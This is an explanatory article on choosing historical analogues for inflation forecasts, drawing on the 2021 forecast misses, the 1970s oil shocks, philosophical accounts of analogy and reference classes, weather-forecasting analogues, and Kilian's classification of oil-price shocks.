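# Choosing a historical analogue for a forecast: shock origin, persistence and the risk of hindsight

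## Background: inflation shocks, the 1970s and why forecasters look to the past

A historical analogue is a past episode that forecasters use as a guide to how a present one will develop. They do this mostly when events look unusual and ordinary methods have little evidence to draw on. In December 2020, for example, standard statistical methods predicted an ordinary year for US inflation, with consumer prices rising by about 3 to 3.5 percent. Prices then rose through 2021 at an annualized average of 6.93 percent, which *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) compares with the forecasts of the time.

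Inflation had reached its highest level since 1982, and Nelson (2022) notes in *How Did It Happen?* that the surge led economists to look back to the 1970s. That comparison suggested high inflation could last for years, which would mislead anyone who relied on it if the two periods were not alike.

### Prices, shocks and regimes

Inflation is a general rise in prices. In the United States, it is usually measured with the consumer price index (CPI), which *Exploring price increases in 2021 and previous periods of inflation* (Bennion, Bergqvist and colleagues, 2022) describes as the average change in what urban consumers pay for a basket of goods and services. The index rose 9.1 percent, from 271.696 in June 2021 to 296.311 in June 2022.

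Even with a single index, there are several ways to state one year's inflation. Prices rose 7.0 percent from December 2020 to December 2021, the headline figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2022) release. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a Washington research group, preferred to compare the last quarter of each year and got 6.7 percent. It also reports in *2021 Inflation Totaled 6.7 Percent* that average prices were only 4.7 percent higher in 2021 than in 2020. Stevanović scales each month's change up to a yearly rate and averages the twelve results. The result is close to the December-to-December figure because the twelve monthly changes together make up the whole rise.

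A shock is an unexpected event that pushes prices or output away from their previous path. An embargo or a blocked port is a supply shock. It takes goods off the market, so prices rise while output falls. In a demand shock, households or governments suddenly try to buy more than the economy can comfortably produce, and prices and output rise together, at least for a while. Bryan's *The Great Inflation* traces the everyday labels for the resulting inflation, "cost-push" and "demand-pull", to the 1970s. The distinction matters to a central bank because its main tool is the interest rate. Higher rates restrain spending, which is appropriate when demand is excessive. But Corbett's *Oil Shock of 1973-74* points out that raising rates in response to an oil shock curbs inflation while deepening the slowdown.

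Persistence is how slowly inflation returns to its usual level after a shock. In *History's Inflation Lessons*, Ari and Ratnovski (2023) summarize a study of 100 inflation shocks since the 1970s. In 40 percent of the countries, inflation had not returned to its earlier rate after five years. In the rest, it took three years on average.

An inflation regime is a period, longer than any one shock, in which inflation follows one stable pattern, set largely by monetary policy and the structure of the economy. The regime that forecasters knew best in 2020 was the Great Moderation, the decades of low, stable inflation in rich countries from the mid-1980s. The monthly record in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *One hundred years of price change* shows that the twelve-month US inflation rate stayed between 1.1 and 4.7 percent from the start of 1992 to the end of 2007.

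### The forecasts for 2021

At the start of 2021, professional forecasters, the Federal Reserve and the Congressional Budget Office all expected inflation of 2.5 percent or less. Stevanović collected the figures below, which are in percent. The Survey of Professional Forecasters is a quarterly poll of economists, and Blue Chip is a monthly one.

| Forecaster | First forecast of 2021 | Last forecast of 2021 | Average over the year |
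|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 2.48 (February) | 4.62 (November) | 3.89 |
| Blue Chip consensus | 2.0 (January) | 4.6 (December) | 3.37 |
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.9 (February) | 3.4 (July) | 2.65 |
| Federal Reserve policy committee | 2.4 (March) | 5.3 (December) | 3.83 |

The averages overstate the forecasters' accuracy because they include late forecasts, made after most of the year's inflation had already occurred. The successive revisions are more informative. In June the Blue Chip consensus was still only 3.3 percent, although prices had risen at annual rates of 6.3 percent in March and 7.5 percent in April.

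Two corrections make the miss somewhat smaller. The Federal Reserve's committee projects the personal consumption expenditures index, not the CPI, and that index rose 5.96 percent on Stevanović's measure. Its March projection was therefore about 3.5 points too low, rather than the 4.5 that a comparison with the CPI would suggest. The Blue Chip panel's forecast ended the year at 4.6 percent, with almost no disagreement among its members. That is so close to the 4.7 percent rise in annual average prices that the panel was probably forecasting the annual average rather than the December-to-December change. Even compared with the 4.7 percent rise, its January forecast was less than half of the outcome.

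Statistical models did no better. Stevanović fitted a simple equation to past inflation using the data available in January 2021, which ran to December 2020. It forecast inflation of 3.52 percent for the year. Five machine-learning methods, which drew on about 128 economic and financial series, gave an average forecast of 3.00 percent. Even when Stevanović refitted the models month by month up to September 2021, the simple equation never forecast more than about 5 percent, and the machine-learning methods kept forecasting a rapid return to pre-pandemic rates.

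### Why calm years are a poor guide to a rare event

A forecasting model of this kind is an equation with a few unknown numbers in it. The forecaster chooses the numbers that best fit past data and then runs the equation forward. Stevanović's simple equation, which statisticians call an ARMA(1,1), is

πₜ = α + ρπₜ₋₁ + εₜ + θεₜ₋₁

Here πₜ is inflation in month t and εₜ is that month's surprise, the part that earlier data did not predict. The coefficient ρ measures persistence. The closer it is to 1, the more of this month's inflation carries into the next. The coefficient θ adjusts for monthly surprises that are noise and reverse quickly. With no further surprises, inflation settles at α/(1 − ρ).

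The best-fitting values for monthly data from January 1960 to December 2020 are α = 0.49 and ρ = 0.86, so the settling point is 0.49/0.14, or 3.5 percent. After the first month, each month of the forecast closes 14 percent of the remaining gap to that level. The forecast for 2021 was therefore almost flat, with inflation staying near its sixty-year norm.

That norm comes mostly from quiet times. The sample has 732 months, and the oil-shock years from 1973 to 1980 supply 96 of them, about 13 percent. Suppose that calm months follow the equation with one intercept, α_N, and months of disrupted supply follow it with a higher one, α_C. Stevanović shows that the estimate from the pooled data is then roughly a weighted average,

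α̂ ≈ (T_N/T)·α_N + (T_C/T)·α_C

where T_N and T_C count the two kinds of month and T is their total. As the share of disrupted months shrinks, the estimate slides toward the calm value, and forecasts for a disrupted period come out too low at every horizon. The survey panels seem to have leaned on calm years even more heavily than the equation did. Their first forecasts for 2021 were a full point or more below its 3.52 percent, close to the inflation of the previous two decades.

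More sophisticated models have the same problem, because in December 2020 there was no data yet from the new regime. Stevanović tried a model that can switch between a low-inflation and a high-inflation state. Its forecast was 3.29 percent, since the recent data gave the high-inflation state a negligible probability. A model whose coefficients drift over time did worst, at 1.73 percent, because it had adapted to the weak prices of 2020.

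The December forecasts alone do not show that anyone reasoned badly. They are biased only if one already knows that a disrupted period has begun. Across all years, including calm ones, forecasts near the long-run norm may be right on average, with an occasional large miss when a rare event occurs. Some of what drove prices up in 2021 also happened after the forecasts were made, such as the American Rescue Plan, a large package of pandemic relief that Congress passed in March. The slow revisions of the following summer are harder to excuse.

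The argument does establish that forecasters cannot identify a rare regime from the data before it arrives. They have to base that judgement on something else, such as an analogue, which replaces a sample of mostly calm years with a period in which the rare event happened. Stevanović's forecasts from 1970s data came much closer to the 2021 outcome, though the published test dates from after that outcome was known. Another option is a reference class, a set of past cases whose spread of outcomes serves as the forecast. The 100 shocks that Ari and Ratnovski discuss could serve as one. For an American forecaster looking for a single episode of high and lasting inflation, the obvious candidate was the 1970s.

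### The 1970s

Inflation was already a problem before the first oil shock. It rose from a little over 1 percent in 1964 to 6.1 percent by December 1969. In 1971 President Nixon froze wages and prices, and by the end of 1972 the rate was down to 3.4 percent. It then rose again well before the embargo, from 3.7 percent in January 1973 to 7.9 percent in October. Food prices rose faster than energy prices at this stage, by 18.8 percent in the year to October compared with 9.1 percent.

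On 19 October 1973, after Nixon asked Congress for emergency aid to Israel, the Arab oil exporters stopped shipments to the United States and began to cut production. According to Corbett, the price of oil rose from $2.90 a barrel before the embargo to $11.65 in January 1974. The exporters lifted the embargo that March, but the price stayed high. American refiners paid an average of $4.08 for a barrel of imported crude in 1973 and $12.52 in 1974, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Crude Oil Refiner Acquisition Costs, 1968-2011* (2012). Consumer price inflation peaked at 12.2 percent in December 1974, in the middle of a severe recession.

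Inflation then fell only part of the way back. By December 1976 the twelve-month rate was 4.8 percent, with food prices almost flat, but prices other than food and energy were still rising at 6.1 percent. The overall rate soon began to climb again.

The second oil shock started with strikes in Iran's oil fields in the autumn of 1978. By January 1979, as the revolution overthrew the Shah, Iranian output had dropped by 4.8 million barrels a day, about 7 percent of world production. Other producers made up part of the loss, and Brookings' *What Iran's 1979 revolution meant for US and global oil markets* puts the net shortfall at 4 to 5 percent. Fearful buyers also hoarded oil, and Graefe, in *Oil Shock of 1978-79*, suggests that this hoarding and strong world demand may have mattered more than the missing Iranian oil. Inflation peaked at 14.7 percent in March and April 1980.

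Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979 and put reducing inflation ahead of short-term employment. The Fed's policy interest rate rose from 11 percent when he took office to a peak of 19 percent in 1981. The economy went through two recessions, and unemployment rose to nearly 11 percent. Inflation was down to 3.9 percent by December 1982, a decline known as the Volcker disinflation.

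The table shows the Bureau of Labor Statistics' twelve-month inflation rates alongside the price of imported crude. The monthly oil prices come from the Energy Information Administration's series *U.S. Crude Oil Imported Acquisition Cost by Refiners*, which begins in 1974. The other oil prices are annual averages.

| Month | Inflation over 12 months | Imported crude, per barrel | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
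| December 1972 | 3.4% | $3.22 (year) | Price controls |
| October 1973 | 7.9% | $4.08 (year) | Embargo begins |
| December 1974 | 12.2% | $12.82 | First peak |
| December 1976 | 4.8% | $13.71 | Low point between the shocks |
| December 1978 | 9.0% | $14.94 | Strikes in Iran |
| March 1980 | 14.7% | $33.42 | Second peak |
| December 1982 | 3.9% | $33.55 (year) | End of the disinflation |

(Bennion and colleagues give the two peaks as 12.3 and 14.8 percent; the tenth of a point makes no difference to the story.)

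Oil prices and inflation did not move together in these years. Between December 1976 and December 1978, inflation nearly doubled while the price of imported oil rose by only 9 percent. In 1982 a barrel cost about as much as it had when inflation peaked in 1980, yet inflation had fallen by almost three quarters. Part of the explanation is arithmetic, since an oil price that stays high but stops rising no longer adds to inflation. Economists dispute the rest, though Nelson reports considerable agreement that monetary policy was too easy for most of the decade.

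The table also shows that forecasters have to choose an analogue window, the exact span of months to borrow, before they can base a forecast on "the 1970s". A window that ends in December 1976 shows a sharp rise in inflation and a fairly quick fall, while one that runs to 1980 also shows a second, higher peak.

### Two later episodes

Forecasters have since compared two episodes with the 1970s. The first is the surge of 2021–22. Bennion and colleagues attribute its start to the pandemic, which brought a semiconductor shortage, congested ports and a recovery in oil demand once lockdowns ended. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in early 2022 raised energy and grain prices further, and twelve-month inflation reached 9.1 percent that June. Writing on VoxEU in 2022, Ha, Kose and Ohnsorge saw similarities to the 1970s in the supply disruptions and the low interest rates that preceded them, but also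 differences large enough to leave the outcome uncertain. Ari and Ratnovski report that inflation in the United States and much of Europe had fallen from about 10 percent to less than 5 by late 2023.

The second episode is the oil shock that began on 28 February 2026. Advisor Perspectives' *Inflation Since 1872* puts American inflation at 4.25 percent in the May CPI release, the highest in more than three years. Forecasters could now choose as a precedent either the 1970s, when inflation came back stronger after its first decline, or the much more recent surge, which had faded far sooner.

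## What makes a past episode similar enough to forecast from

Forecasting from a historical analogue is a form of argument by analogy, which philosophers have studied since Aristotle. In one of Aristotle's examples, the Athenians should expect to suffer if they make war on their neighbours, the Thebans, because the Thebans suffered from making war on their own neighbours, the Phocians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reduces such arguments to a simple form in which two things are alike in some known respects, one has a further feature, and so the other plausibly has it too.

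Bad arguments fit that form as well as good ones do. A forecaster needs a fuller version:

1. The past episode had certain features, F, and an outcome, O, followed.
2. The present episode also has F.
3. In the past episode, F brought about O.
4. Nothing else that matters to O differs between the two episodes.
5. So forecasters should expect O now.

Anyone who accepts all four premises will find the conclusion hard to reject. But the premises are uncertain, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

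### Describing the two episodes

A forecaster who uses the 1970s as a guide to American inflation in the middle of 2022 has to make choices even in describing what happened in the past. The outcome O includes the second, higher peak only if the analogue window runs to 1980. The features need the same care, because inflation was already climbing well before the 1973 embargo, which is easy to mistake for the start of the trouble.

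Whether the present has F also depends on how F is worded. "An oil embargo" is too narrow to cover 2021. "A disruption of supply" covers the semiconductor shortage, but probably also covers something in almost any year.

John Maynard Keynes, in work from 1921 that the Encyclopedia summarizes, sorted the features of two cases into a positive analogy (known likenesses), a negative analogy (known differences) and a neutral analogy (features of the past case that may or may not have a counterpart in the present). For a forecaster in mid-2022, a short version might have looked like this:

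| | The 1970s | Mid-2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Known likeness | Supply disruptions raised energy prices | The same |
| Known likeness | Interest rates were low beforehand | The same |
| Known difference | Inflation had been a problem since the 1960s | Inflation had mostly been low since the mid-1980s |
| Unknown | Monetary policy stayed too easy for most of the decade | Would it stay too easy again? |
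| Outcome to forecast | Inflation fell, then rose to a second peak | Would it do so again? |

The unknown in the fourth row, the policy response, may matter most. The record of the 1970s includes everything the Federal Reserve did in response to inflation, while in mid-2022 most of the response was still to come. A forecaster who expects the old outcome to repeat is also guessing, often without noticing, how today's policymakers will behave.

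### Why counting likenesses does not work

Counting likenesses is an obvious but flawed way to judge a match. John Stuart Mill proposed in 1843 that if two things share nine of their ten known properties, the chance that they share some further property is 0.9. The Encyclopedia raises two objections. Nobody knows how to count properties, since "supply disruption" is one likeness, or four if the forecaster lists oil, grain, chips and ports separately. The count also depends on who makes it, because an advocate of the analogue will look for likenesses and a critic will look for differences. And many likenesses are irrelevant to the forecast, such as the Federal Reserve having twelve regional banks in both 1973 and 2022.

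The psychologist Dedre Gentner offers a better measure in *Analogy* (2025), which defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. The 1973 embargo and the 2021 chip shortage have little in common on the surface, but the same relations may hold in both: an input that many industries need becomes scarce, firms bid up its price and pass on the cost, and workers ask for higher pay to keep up. Two jumps in the oil price can look the same on a chart but differ in their relations if one follows a loss of supply and the other a boom in demand.

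In Gentner's original 1983 theory, an analogy becomes stronger as it matches more of these interlocking relations. The Encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less then than it does now. But cold makes life less likely, so ancient Mars is more likely to have had life despite being the poorer match.

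In 1971, President Nixon froze wages and prices to hold down inflation. An economy without such controls is less similar to the 1971 economy, and its prices may rise sooner because of that difference.

### The causal link and the difference that breaks it

The importance of a similarity therefore depends on how it affects the outcome. The philosopher Mary Hesse made this a formal condition in 1966, requiring that the features the two cases share be causally related to the feature being predicted. She added that the argument fails if the new case lacks an essential property or causal relation of the old one. For example, physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a flowing fluid. In Hesse's view, that analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved.

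The demand for a causal link may be too strict in general. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Metal points attracted the electrical fluid, so he guessed that they would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and the attraction to metal points, but a strong correlation made the guess worth testing.

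An inflation forecaster has only a handful of past episodes, too few to establish a correlation, and cannot rerun an oil shock to see what happens. Causal claims therefore have to come from economic theory or from evidence about other countries and periods.

The main dispute about the 1970s is what caused the decade's inflation. If expensive oil caused it, the analogue applies whenever there is an oil shock. If easy monetary policy caused it, the analogue does not apply to an oil shock under a strict central bank. Between the two oil shocks, inflation climbed steeply while oil prices rose only a little, which is evidence against the simple oil account. This does not prove the monetary account, because other things also changed in those years.

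The Encyclopedia describes a 2010 theory by the philosopher Paul Bartha that turns these ideas into a procedure. An advocate of the analogy first explains how the shared features were linked to the outcome in the past case. This link shows which features are critical. The advocate then checks whether the new case is known to lack any of them. Bartha calls such a gap a critical disanalogy, and a single one defeats the argument, however many other features the cases share. A difference that plays no part in the link doesn't weaken the argument, even if it is striking.

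An analogy that passes the test is plausible enough to take seriously, but no formula can turn that plausibility into a probability. John Norton, another philosopher of science, argues that each good analogy depends on particular facts about its subject and that no general rule can replace them. Bartha (2020) disagrees with parts of Norton's theory but calls Norton "surely right" that analogical reasoning has no universal logic. So a forecaster who wants to give a 60 percent chance of a second inflation peak needs another source for that number.

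### How an analogue differs from other uses of the past

A forecaster can take a probability from a reference class without explaining why the outcome occurs. The 100 inflation shocks that Ari and Ratnovski discuss imply a chance of about 40 percent that inflation will not be back to its earlier rate after five years.

Trend extrapolation extends the recent path of a series and uses no other episode. Extrapolating from the price rises of April 2021 would have given annual inflation of 7.5 percent, but no indication of when the surge would end.

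A causal model is a set of equations describing how factors like oil prices, wages and interest rates affect inflation. A forecaster can use it to forecast inflation in circumstances that have never occurred, provided the equations still hold.

Like a causal model, an analogue includes a claim about what caused what. But the claim can be much vaguer than an equation, because the quantities come from the past episode. A forecaster may believe that a supply shock under easy monetary policy leads to persistent inflation without knowing how high inflation will go or how long it will last, and can take one estimate of each from the 1970s.

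Davies and Russell (1987), cited in the Encyclopedia, described the ideal conditions for predicting from a single past case. Suppose a used car's year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history fully determine its value to a given buyer. Then one car's value is enough to predict the value of any other car that matches it on all six points. Economists have no such complete list of the factors that determine inflation.

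### The reference class problem

A forecaster who uses a reference class instead of a favourite episode still has to choose the class. The logician John Venn pointed out in 1876 that every event has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, an Englishman of fifty with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to both the class of Englishmen of fifty and the class of people with tuberculosis, which have different survival rates. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, later named this the reference class problem.

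American inflation in 2021 could be grouped with other inflation shocks since the 1970s, with inflation shocks in rich countries, with recoveries from a pandemic, or with periods of rising oil prices. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of the 100 shocks struck rich countries and that inflation failed to return to its earlier rate in 6 of those 30. The rich-country shocks would then give a 20 percent chance of lasting inflation, compared with 40 percent for the full set.

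*Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth* (Theising, Wied and Ziggel, 2022) describes a conflict between using as many cases as possible and keeping every case comparable to the one at hand. Narrowing the class excludes irrelevant cases but can leave few to learn from, so a narrower class is not always better.

Basic statistics can put a price on narrowness. If a fraction p of comparable shocks lead to lasting inflation, an estimate of p from n independent cases has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of

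√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.4, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for 100 cases, 20 points for six cases and 49 points for one. A broad class has a small error of this kind, but its irrelevant cases may shift the estimate away from the right rate by some amount b. Judged by average squared error, six perfectly matched cases beat 100 mixed ones only if

b² > 0.24 × (1/6 − 1/100)

which requires b to be more than about 19 percentage points. The irrelevant cases would have to distort the estimate badly before it paid to discard them.

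The calculation somewhat understates the error for the broad class. Countries that faced the same rise in oil prices are not independent cases, so 100 shocks hold less information than 100 separate trials. A single episode, with an error of 49 points, provides almost no evidence of how often an outcome occurs, so its value for forecasting has to come from the causal claim.

Forecasters can test which class of past cases works best when they have plenty of data. Theising and colleagues forecast the sales growth of American companies by grouping each company with past cases that were close to it on one characteristic. They compared the characteristics in an out-of-sample test on 303,628 yearly observations of 21,808 firms, in which each forecast drew only on cases whose outcomes were already known at the forecast date. If a class is well chosen, about a tenth of the actual results should fall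 in each tenth of the predicted distribution. Grouping by past operating margin, the share of sales that a firm keeps as operating profit, did particularly well. American inflation alone provides too little data for a comparable test.

### Why close matches are scarce

The United States had six episodes of inflation above 5 percent between 1945 and 2020. Suppose a forecaster wants to match only three features: the origin of the shock, the persistence of inflation and the stance of monetary policy. If each feature has three possible values, there are 27 combinations. Six episodes can cover at most six of them, so at least 21 have no precedent.

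If all the combinations were equally likely, the chance that at least one of the six episodes matched a new one would be 1 − (26/27)⁶, or about 20 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of features. Its last column shows the length of record needed to contain one match on average, if such episodes kept occurring about every twelve and a half years.

| Features to match, at three levels each | Combinations | Chance of a match among six episodes | Record needed for one match on average |
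|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 51% | about 110 years |
| 3 | 27 | 20% | about 340 years |
| 4 | 81 | 7% | about 1,000 years |
| 5 | 243 | 2% | about 3,000 years |

The real odds are probably better, because some features, such as easy monetary policy and persistent inflation, may often occur together. A forecaster can also use coarser levels. With two levels for each of three features, there are only eight combinations, and the chance of a match rises to 55 percent. But "high inflation" might then have to cover both 5 percent and 14 percent.

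### What happened when weather forecasters tried it

Weather forecasters faced the same problem with far more data. Until the First World War, they relied largely on remembering past weather maps that looked like the current one. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched systematically for such analogues. *An Analytic Study of the Predictability of the Flow in a Dish-Pan* (Dockery, 1972), a thesis Lorenz supervised, reports the results.

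Lorenz used five years of measurements at three levels of the atmosphere to compare states from the same season in different years. He found no truly good match among more than 400,000 pairs. The difference between the closest two states was more than half the average difference. Finding a pair that differed by only half the average would have taken an estimated 140 years of data.

The meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated in 1994 that forecasters would have to wait about 10³⁰ years to find two wind patterns over the whole Northern Hemisphere that match to within measurement error. The universe is roughly 10¹⁰ years old. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* (2014), an article on the American government site climate.gov, cites his estimate.

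*The prediction of future from the past*, an introduction to the mathematics of analogues, explains why the numbers grow so quickly. Take a system with D independent features, each of which varies over a range L. The average wait until it returns to within a distance ε of its present state grows roughly as

(L/ε)^D

The 27 combinations come from the same expression, with L/ε = 3 and D = 3. Whether the record contains a good match depends mainly on the number of features, and a good match can be hard to find even in systems that are not chaotic. Chaos, the rapid growth of small differences, limits how long a good match stays useful, and people often blame it for the failure of long-range weather forecasts. Prediction from past records does work for tides.

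Forecasters can also find matches more easily by comparing smaller areas. In a 1989 paper, van den Dool found no good match for large areas in 30 years of data, but usually found several for a circle about 900 kilometres in radius. Short-range forecasts from these local analogues were more accurate than assuming that the weather would not change.

Episodes matched on only one measure can turn out very differently. In the autumn of 2014, forecasters were unsure whether an El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, was about to develop. The climate.gov article picked out the six years since 1950 in which sea temperatures had followed the most similar path over the preceding 13 months. An El Niño developed in three of the six. Sea temperatures the following January ranged from 0.3 degrees below normal to 1.4 degrees above. That range was somewhat narrower than six random years would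 have given, but wider than the best forecasting models gave.

Comparing inflation charts can mislead a forecaster, because two series can follow the same path for a year and then diverge if different forces are driving them.

By 2014 meteorologists had largely abandoned analogue systems for seasonal forecasts because modern models were more accurate. In *Detecting trends in extratropical storms using analogues*, Thompson, Pinto and colleagues (2025) still use analogues to assess how extreme weather is changing, though they note that finding the best ones requires many methodological choices.

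The case for abandoning analogues is weaker in economics because the competing models are less reliable, as the inflation forecasts of December 2020 showed. But past cases are also scarcer, and how much this matters depends on how many features govern inflation, which economists do not know. Six episodes might well include a usable match if two or three features dominate, but almost certainly do not if a dozen matter.

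### A test to apply before forecasting

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, two Harvard professors, wrote *Thinking in Time* to help officials use history without being misled by it. Harvard Business Review's *Harvard Business Essentials, Decision Making* (2005) lists their method's five questions: what is known about the situation, what is unclear, what is presumed, how it resembles past events and how it differs from them. Officials set out the facts of the present before anyone proposes a comparison. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Neustadt and May wanted to slow the "plunge toward action" and keep people from treating early analogies as answers.

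A list of differences between two episodes does not show which ones matter, but combining it with Bartha's concept of a critical disanalogy gives a usable test. At the forecast date, the forecaster writes down how the past episode's features caused its outcome, then the known differences between that episode and the present one, and then the difference that would invalidate the forecast.

For the 1970s and mid-2022, the link might be that supply shocks raised prices, the central bank kept policy easy, and firms and workers came to expect inflation and built it into prices and wages. The differences would include the long period of low inflation before 2021 and the absence of an embargo by the Arab oil exporters. The forecast would still hold without an embargo, because this link requires only a rise in costs from any source. It would no longer hold if the central bank raised interest rates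 early and kept them high, because policy would not be easy.

A forecaster who blamed the 1970s on oil alone would write a different condition, perhaps that the analogue fails if oil prices fall back quickly. Writing the conditions down would let both forecasters know, before they saw the outcome, what should make them give up the comparison, though it would not settle which account of the 1970s is right.

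## Matching the origin of the shock

A forecaster checking whether a past episode had similar causes to the current one has to start with the shock origin, meaning what set the episode off. A loss of supply and a surge in demand can raise prices by the same amount, but what happens to prices afterward can differ. After a loss of supply, the forecast depends mainly on when the missing goods return, while after a surge in demand it depends on how long the extra spending lasts and whether the central bank restrains it.

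### Reading the origin from prices and output

Economists cannot observe a shock directly, so they infer its origin from how prices and quantities move together. In a simple market, buyers want a quantity q = d − bp at price p, and sellers offer q = s + cp. Here d is the strength of demand and s the strength of supply, while b and c measure how strongly buyers and sellers respond to the price. The market settles at

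p = (d − s)/(b + c) and q = (cd + bs)/(b + c)

If b and c are both 1, a fall of 2 in s raises the price by 1, and so does a rise of 2 in d. But the quantity falls by 1 when supply shrinks and rises by 1 when demand grows.

Most real episodes contain both demand and supply shocks. Suppose the price has risen by 3 and the quantity has not changed. If b and c are both 1, demand and supply each account for half of the rise. If sellers respond only half as strongly (c = 0.5), demand accounts for two thirds. If they cannot respond at all (c = 0), demand accounts for all of it. Two economists who agree on the data can therefore disagree about the origin of the shock if they assume different slopes.

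### Three kinds of oil shock

Oil is a harder case because people buy it out of fear of future shortages as well as for immediate use. Kilian (2009), in *Not All Oil Price Shocks Are Alike*, separated the two motives with a model of the world oil market, using monthly data from 1973 to 2007 on oil production, inflation-adjusted oil prices, and world economic activity. Kilian measured activity by the cost of shipping dry cargo such as grain and iron ore, which rises when trade is strong and few ships are idle.

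The model predicts each month's values from the previous 24 months. Kilian then assigned the unpredicted part to three shocks, in this order:

1. Any surprise in oil production is a supply shock. This assumes that producers take at least a month to respond to a change in demand.
2. Any surprise in world activity that the supply shock does not explain is a global demand shock. This assumes that a jump in the price of oil takes at least a month to slow the world economy.
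3. Whatever remains of the surprise in the oil price is a shock to demand for oil in particular. Kilian interprets it as precautionary demand, which is buying to insure against a future shortage.

The estimated effects differ a good deal:

| Shock | Price of oil | US output | US consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost oil supply | Small rise for about eight months | Falls at once, most clearly in the first two years | Almost no change |
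| Stronger global demand | Large, lasting rise, much of it delayed by half a year | Slight rise in the first year, then a fall | Sustained rise, greatest in the third year |
| Stronger precautionary demand | Large, immediate and lasting rise | Gradual fall, greatest after three years | Sustained rise |

An inflation forecast based on "the last time oil prices jumped" could therefore be badly wrong if the origin was different. In these results, lost oil production by itself hardly moved American consumer prices, partly because producers elsewhere pumped more. Fear of a shortage lowered US output and raised US prices, even if no oil had been lost. That combination is the usual textbook sign of lost supply, so American data alone cannot distinguish an actual loss of oil from the fear of one.

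For the second oil shock of the 1970s, Kilian found strong global demand from 1978 to 1980 and a surge of precautionary demand in 1979, but no worldwide loss of production in 1978 or 1979. That seems to conflict with Brookings' estimate of a net shortfall of 4 to 5 percent. The two probably differ because the shortfall was worst for a few months around the Iranian revolution, while Kilian described yearly averages.

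*Not All Oil Price Shocks Are Alike. A Replication of Kilian* (Ryan and Michieka, 2024) repeated the analysis with newer data and reached similar conclusions. However, a replication cannot test the assumptions it shares with the original, and Kilian's model sets c to zero within the month, so it counts a price rise with no change in production as demand. Caldara, Iacoviello and Cavallo (2016), who measured activity by industrial production, found that oil supply mattered as much as oil-specific demand and that global demand played only a minor role. When Kilian replaced shipping costs with the industrial production of rich countries, much of the rise in oil prices after 2002 appeared to be precautionary instead, probably because that measure leaves out the growth of China and India.

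These disagreements make the exact shares unreliable, but the general point still holds because, in both sets of estimates, a mixture of shocks drives oil prices.

### Were the 1970s a supply shock?

People usually blame the two losses of oil supply in the 1970s for the decade's high inflation and recessions. In a 1979 book, the Princeton economist Alan Blinder attributed the inflation of 1973–74 to food prices and the removal of President Nixon's price controls in 1974, as well as oil prices, and concluded that the Federal Reserve had made little difference.

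Barsky and Kilian (2002), in *Do We Really Know that Oil Caused the Great Stagflation?*, blamed monetary policy rather than oil for the stagflation of the 1970s. Their best evidence is the timing of other commodity price rises. The price of scrap metal nearly doubled between October 1972 and October 1973, mostly before the oil embargo, and lumber and wood pulp prices also rose steeply in the early 1970s. Barsky and Kilian knew of no lost supply in these markets, whereas a worldwide boom in demand would explain all the increases. They argued that oil prices rose later because most oil was sold under long-term contracts, whose prices adjusted slowly.

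They also had to explain how excess demand could lead to high inflation in a recession. In their model, some firms are slow to notice that monetary policy has changed:

pₜ = ωₜ(2pₜ₋₁ − pₜ₋₂) + (1 − ωₜ)[pₜ + β(yₜ − y*)]

Here p is the price level and y − y* is the gap between output and its sustainable level, all in logarithms. A share ω of "sleepy" firms keep raising their prices at last quarter's rate, while the others respond to current demand. The sleepy share shrinks as e^(−0.08t), so after eight quarters about 47 percent of firms are responding to current demand.

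Suppose the central bank speeds up money growth by 4 percentage points a year. At first the extra money mostly raises output, because few firms have changed their pricing. Inflation climbs as more firms do so, until prices are rising faster than the money supply. The money supply then buys less each quarter, and output falls while inflation is still rising. Barsky and Kilian modelled this expansion as starting in early 1971 and compared the results with what happened. The figures are annual percentages, and inflation is the change in the GDP deflator, an index of the prices of everything produced in the country.

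| Period | Inflation, model | Inflation, actual | Growth, model | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1971 to autumn 1973 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Late 1973 to early 1975 | 10.4 | 9.6 | −3.0 | −1.8 |

The fit is less impressive than it looks because Barsky and Kilian chose the 0.08 to match the timing of the ups and downs of these same years, and they admit that the starting date was somewhat arbitrary. When they applied the model to the Volcker disinflation, it put the low point of inflation in 1984, two years too early. Still, the model shows that rising prices and falling output together can mean either lost supply or the late stage of a boom in demand.

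Olivier Blanchard, an economist at MIT, accepted part of the argument in a published comment. Even without the oil shock, he wrote, the boom would have led to higher inflation or a slowdown in 1974 and 1975. But he did not think that money alone could explain what followed. Unemployment averaged 6.4 percent from 1973 to 1975, well above the "natural" rate at which inflation is stable, and yet inflation rose by about 5 points. In the standard relation

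π − πᵉ = −a(u − ū)

unemployment u above the natural rate ū keeps inflation π below expected inflation πᵉ. Inflation could then rise only if people expected it to rise even faster, and people who are slow to learn would expect the opposite. A supply shock removes the puzzle by raising ū. Barsky replied that the firms that had woken up might react strongly enough to produce the necessary expectations, so the objection weakens the monetary account without quite refuting it.

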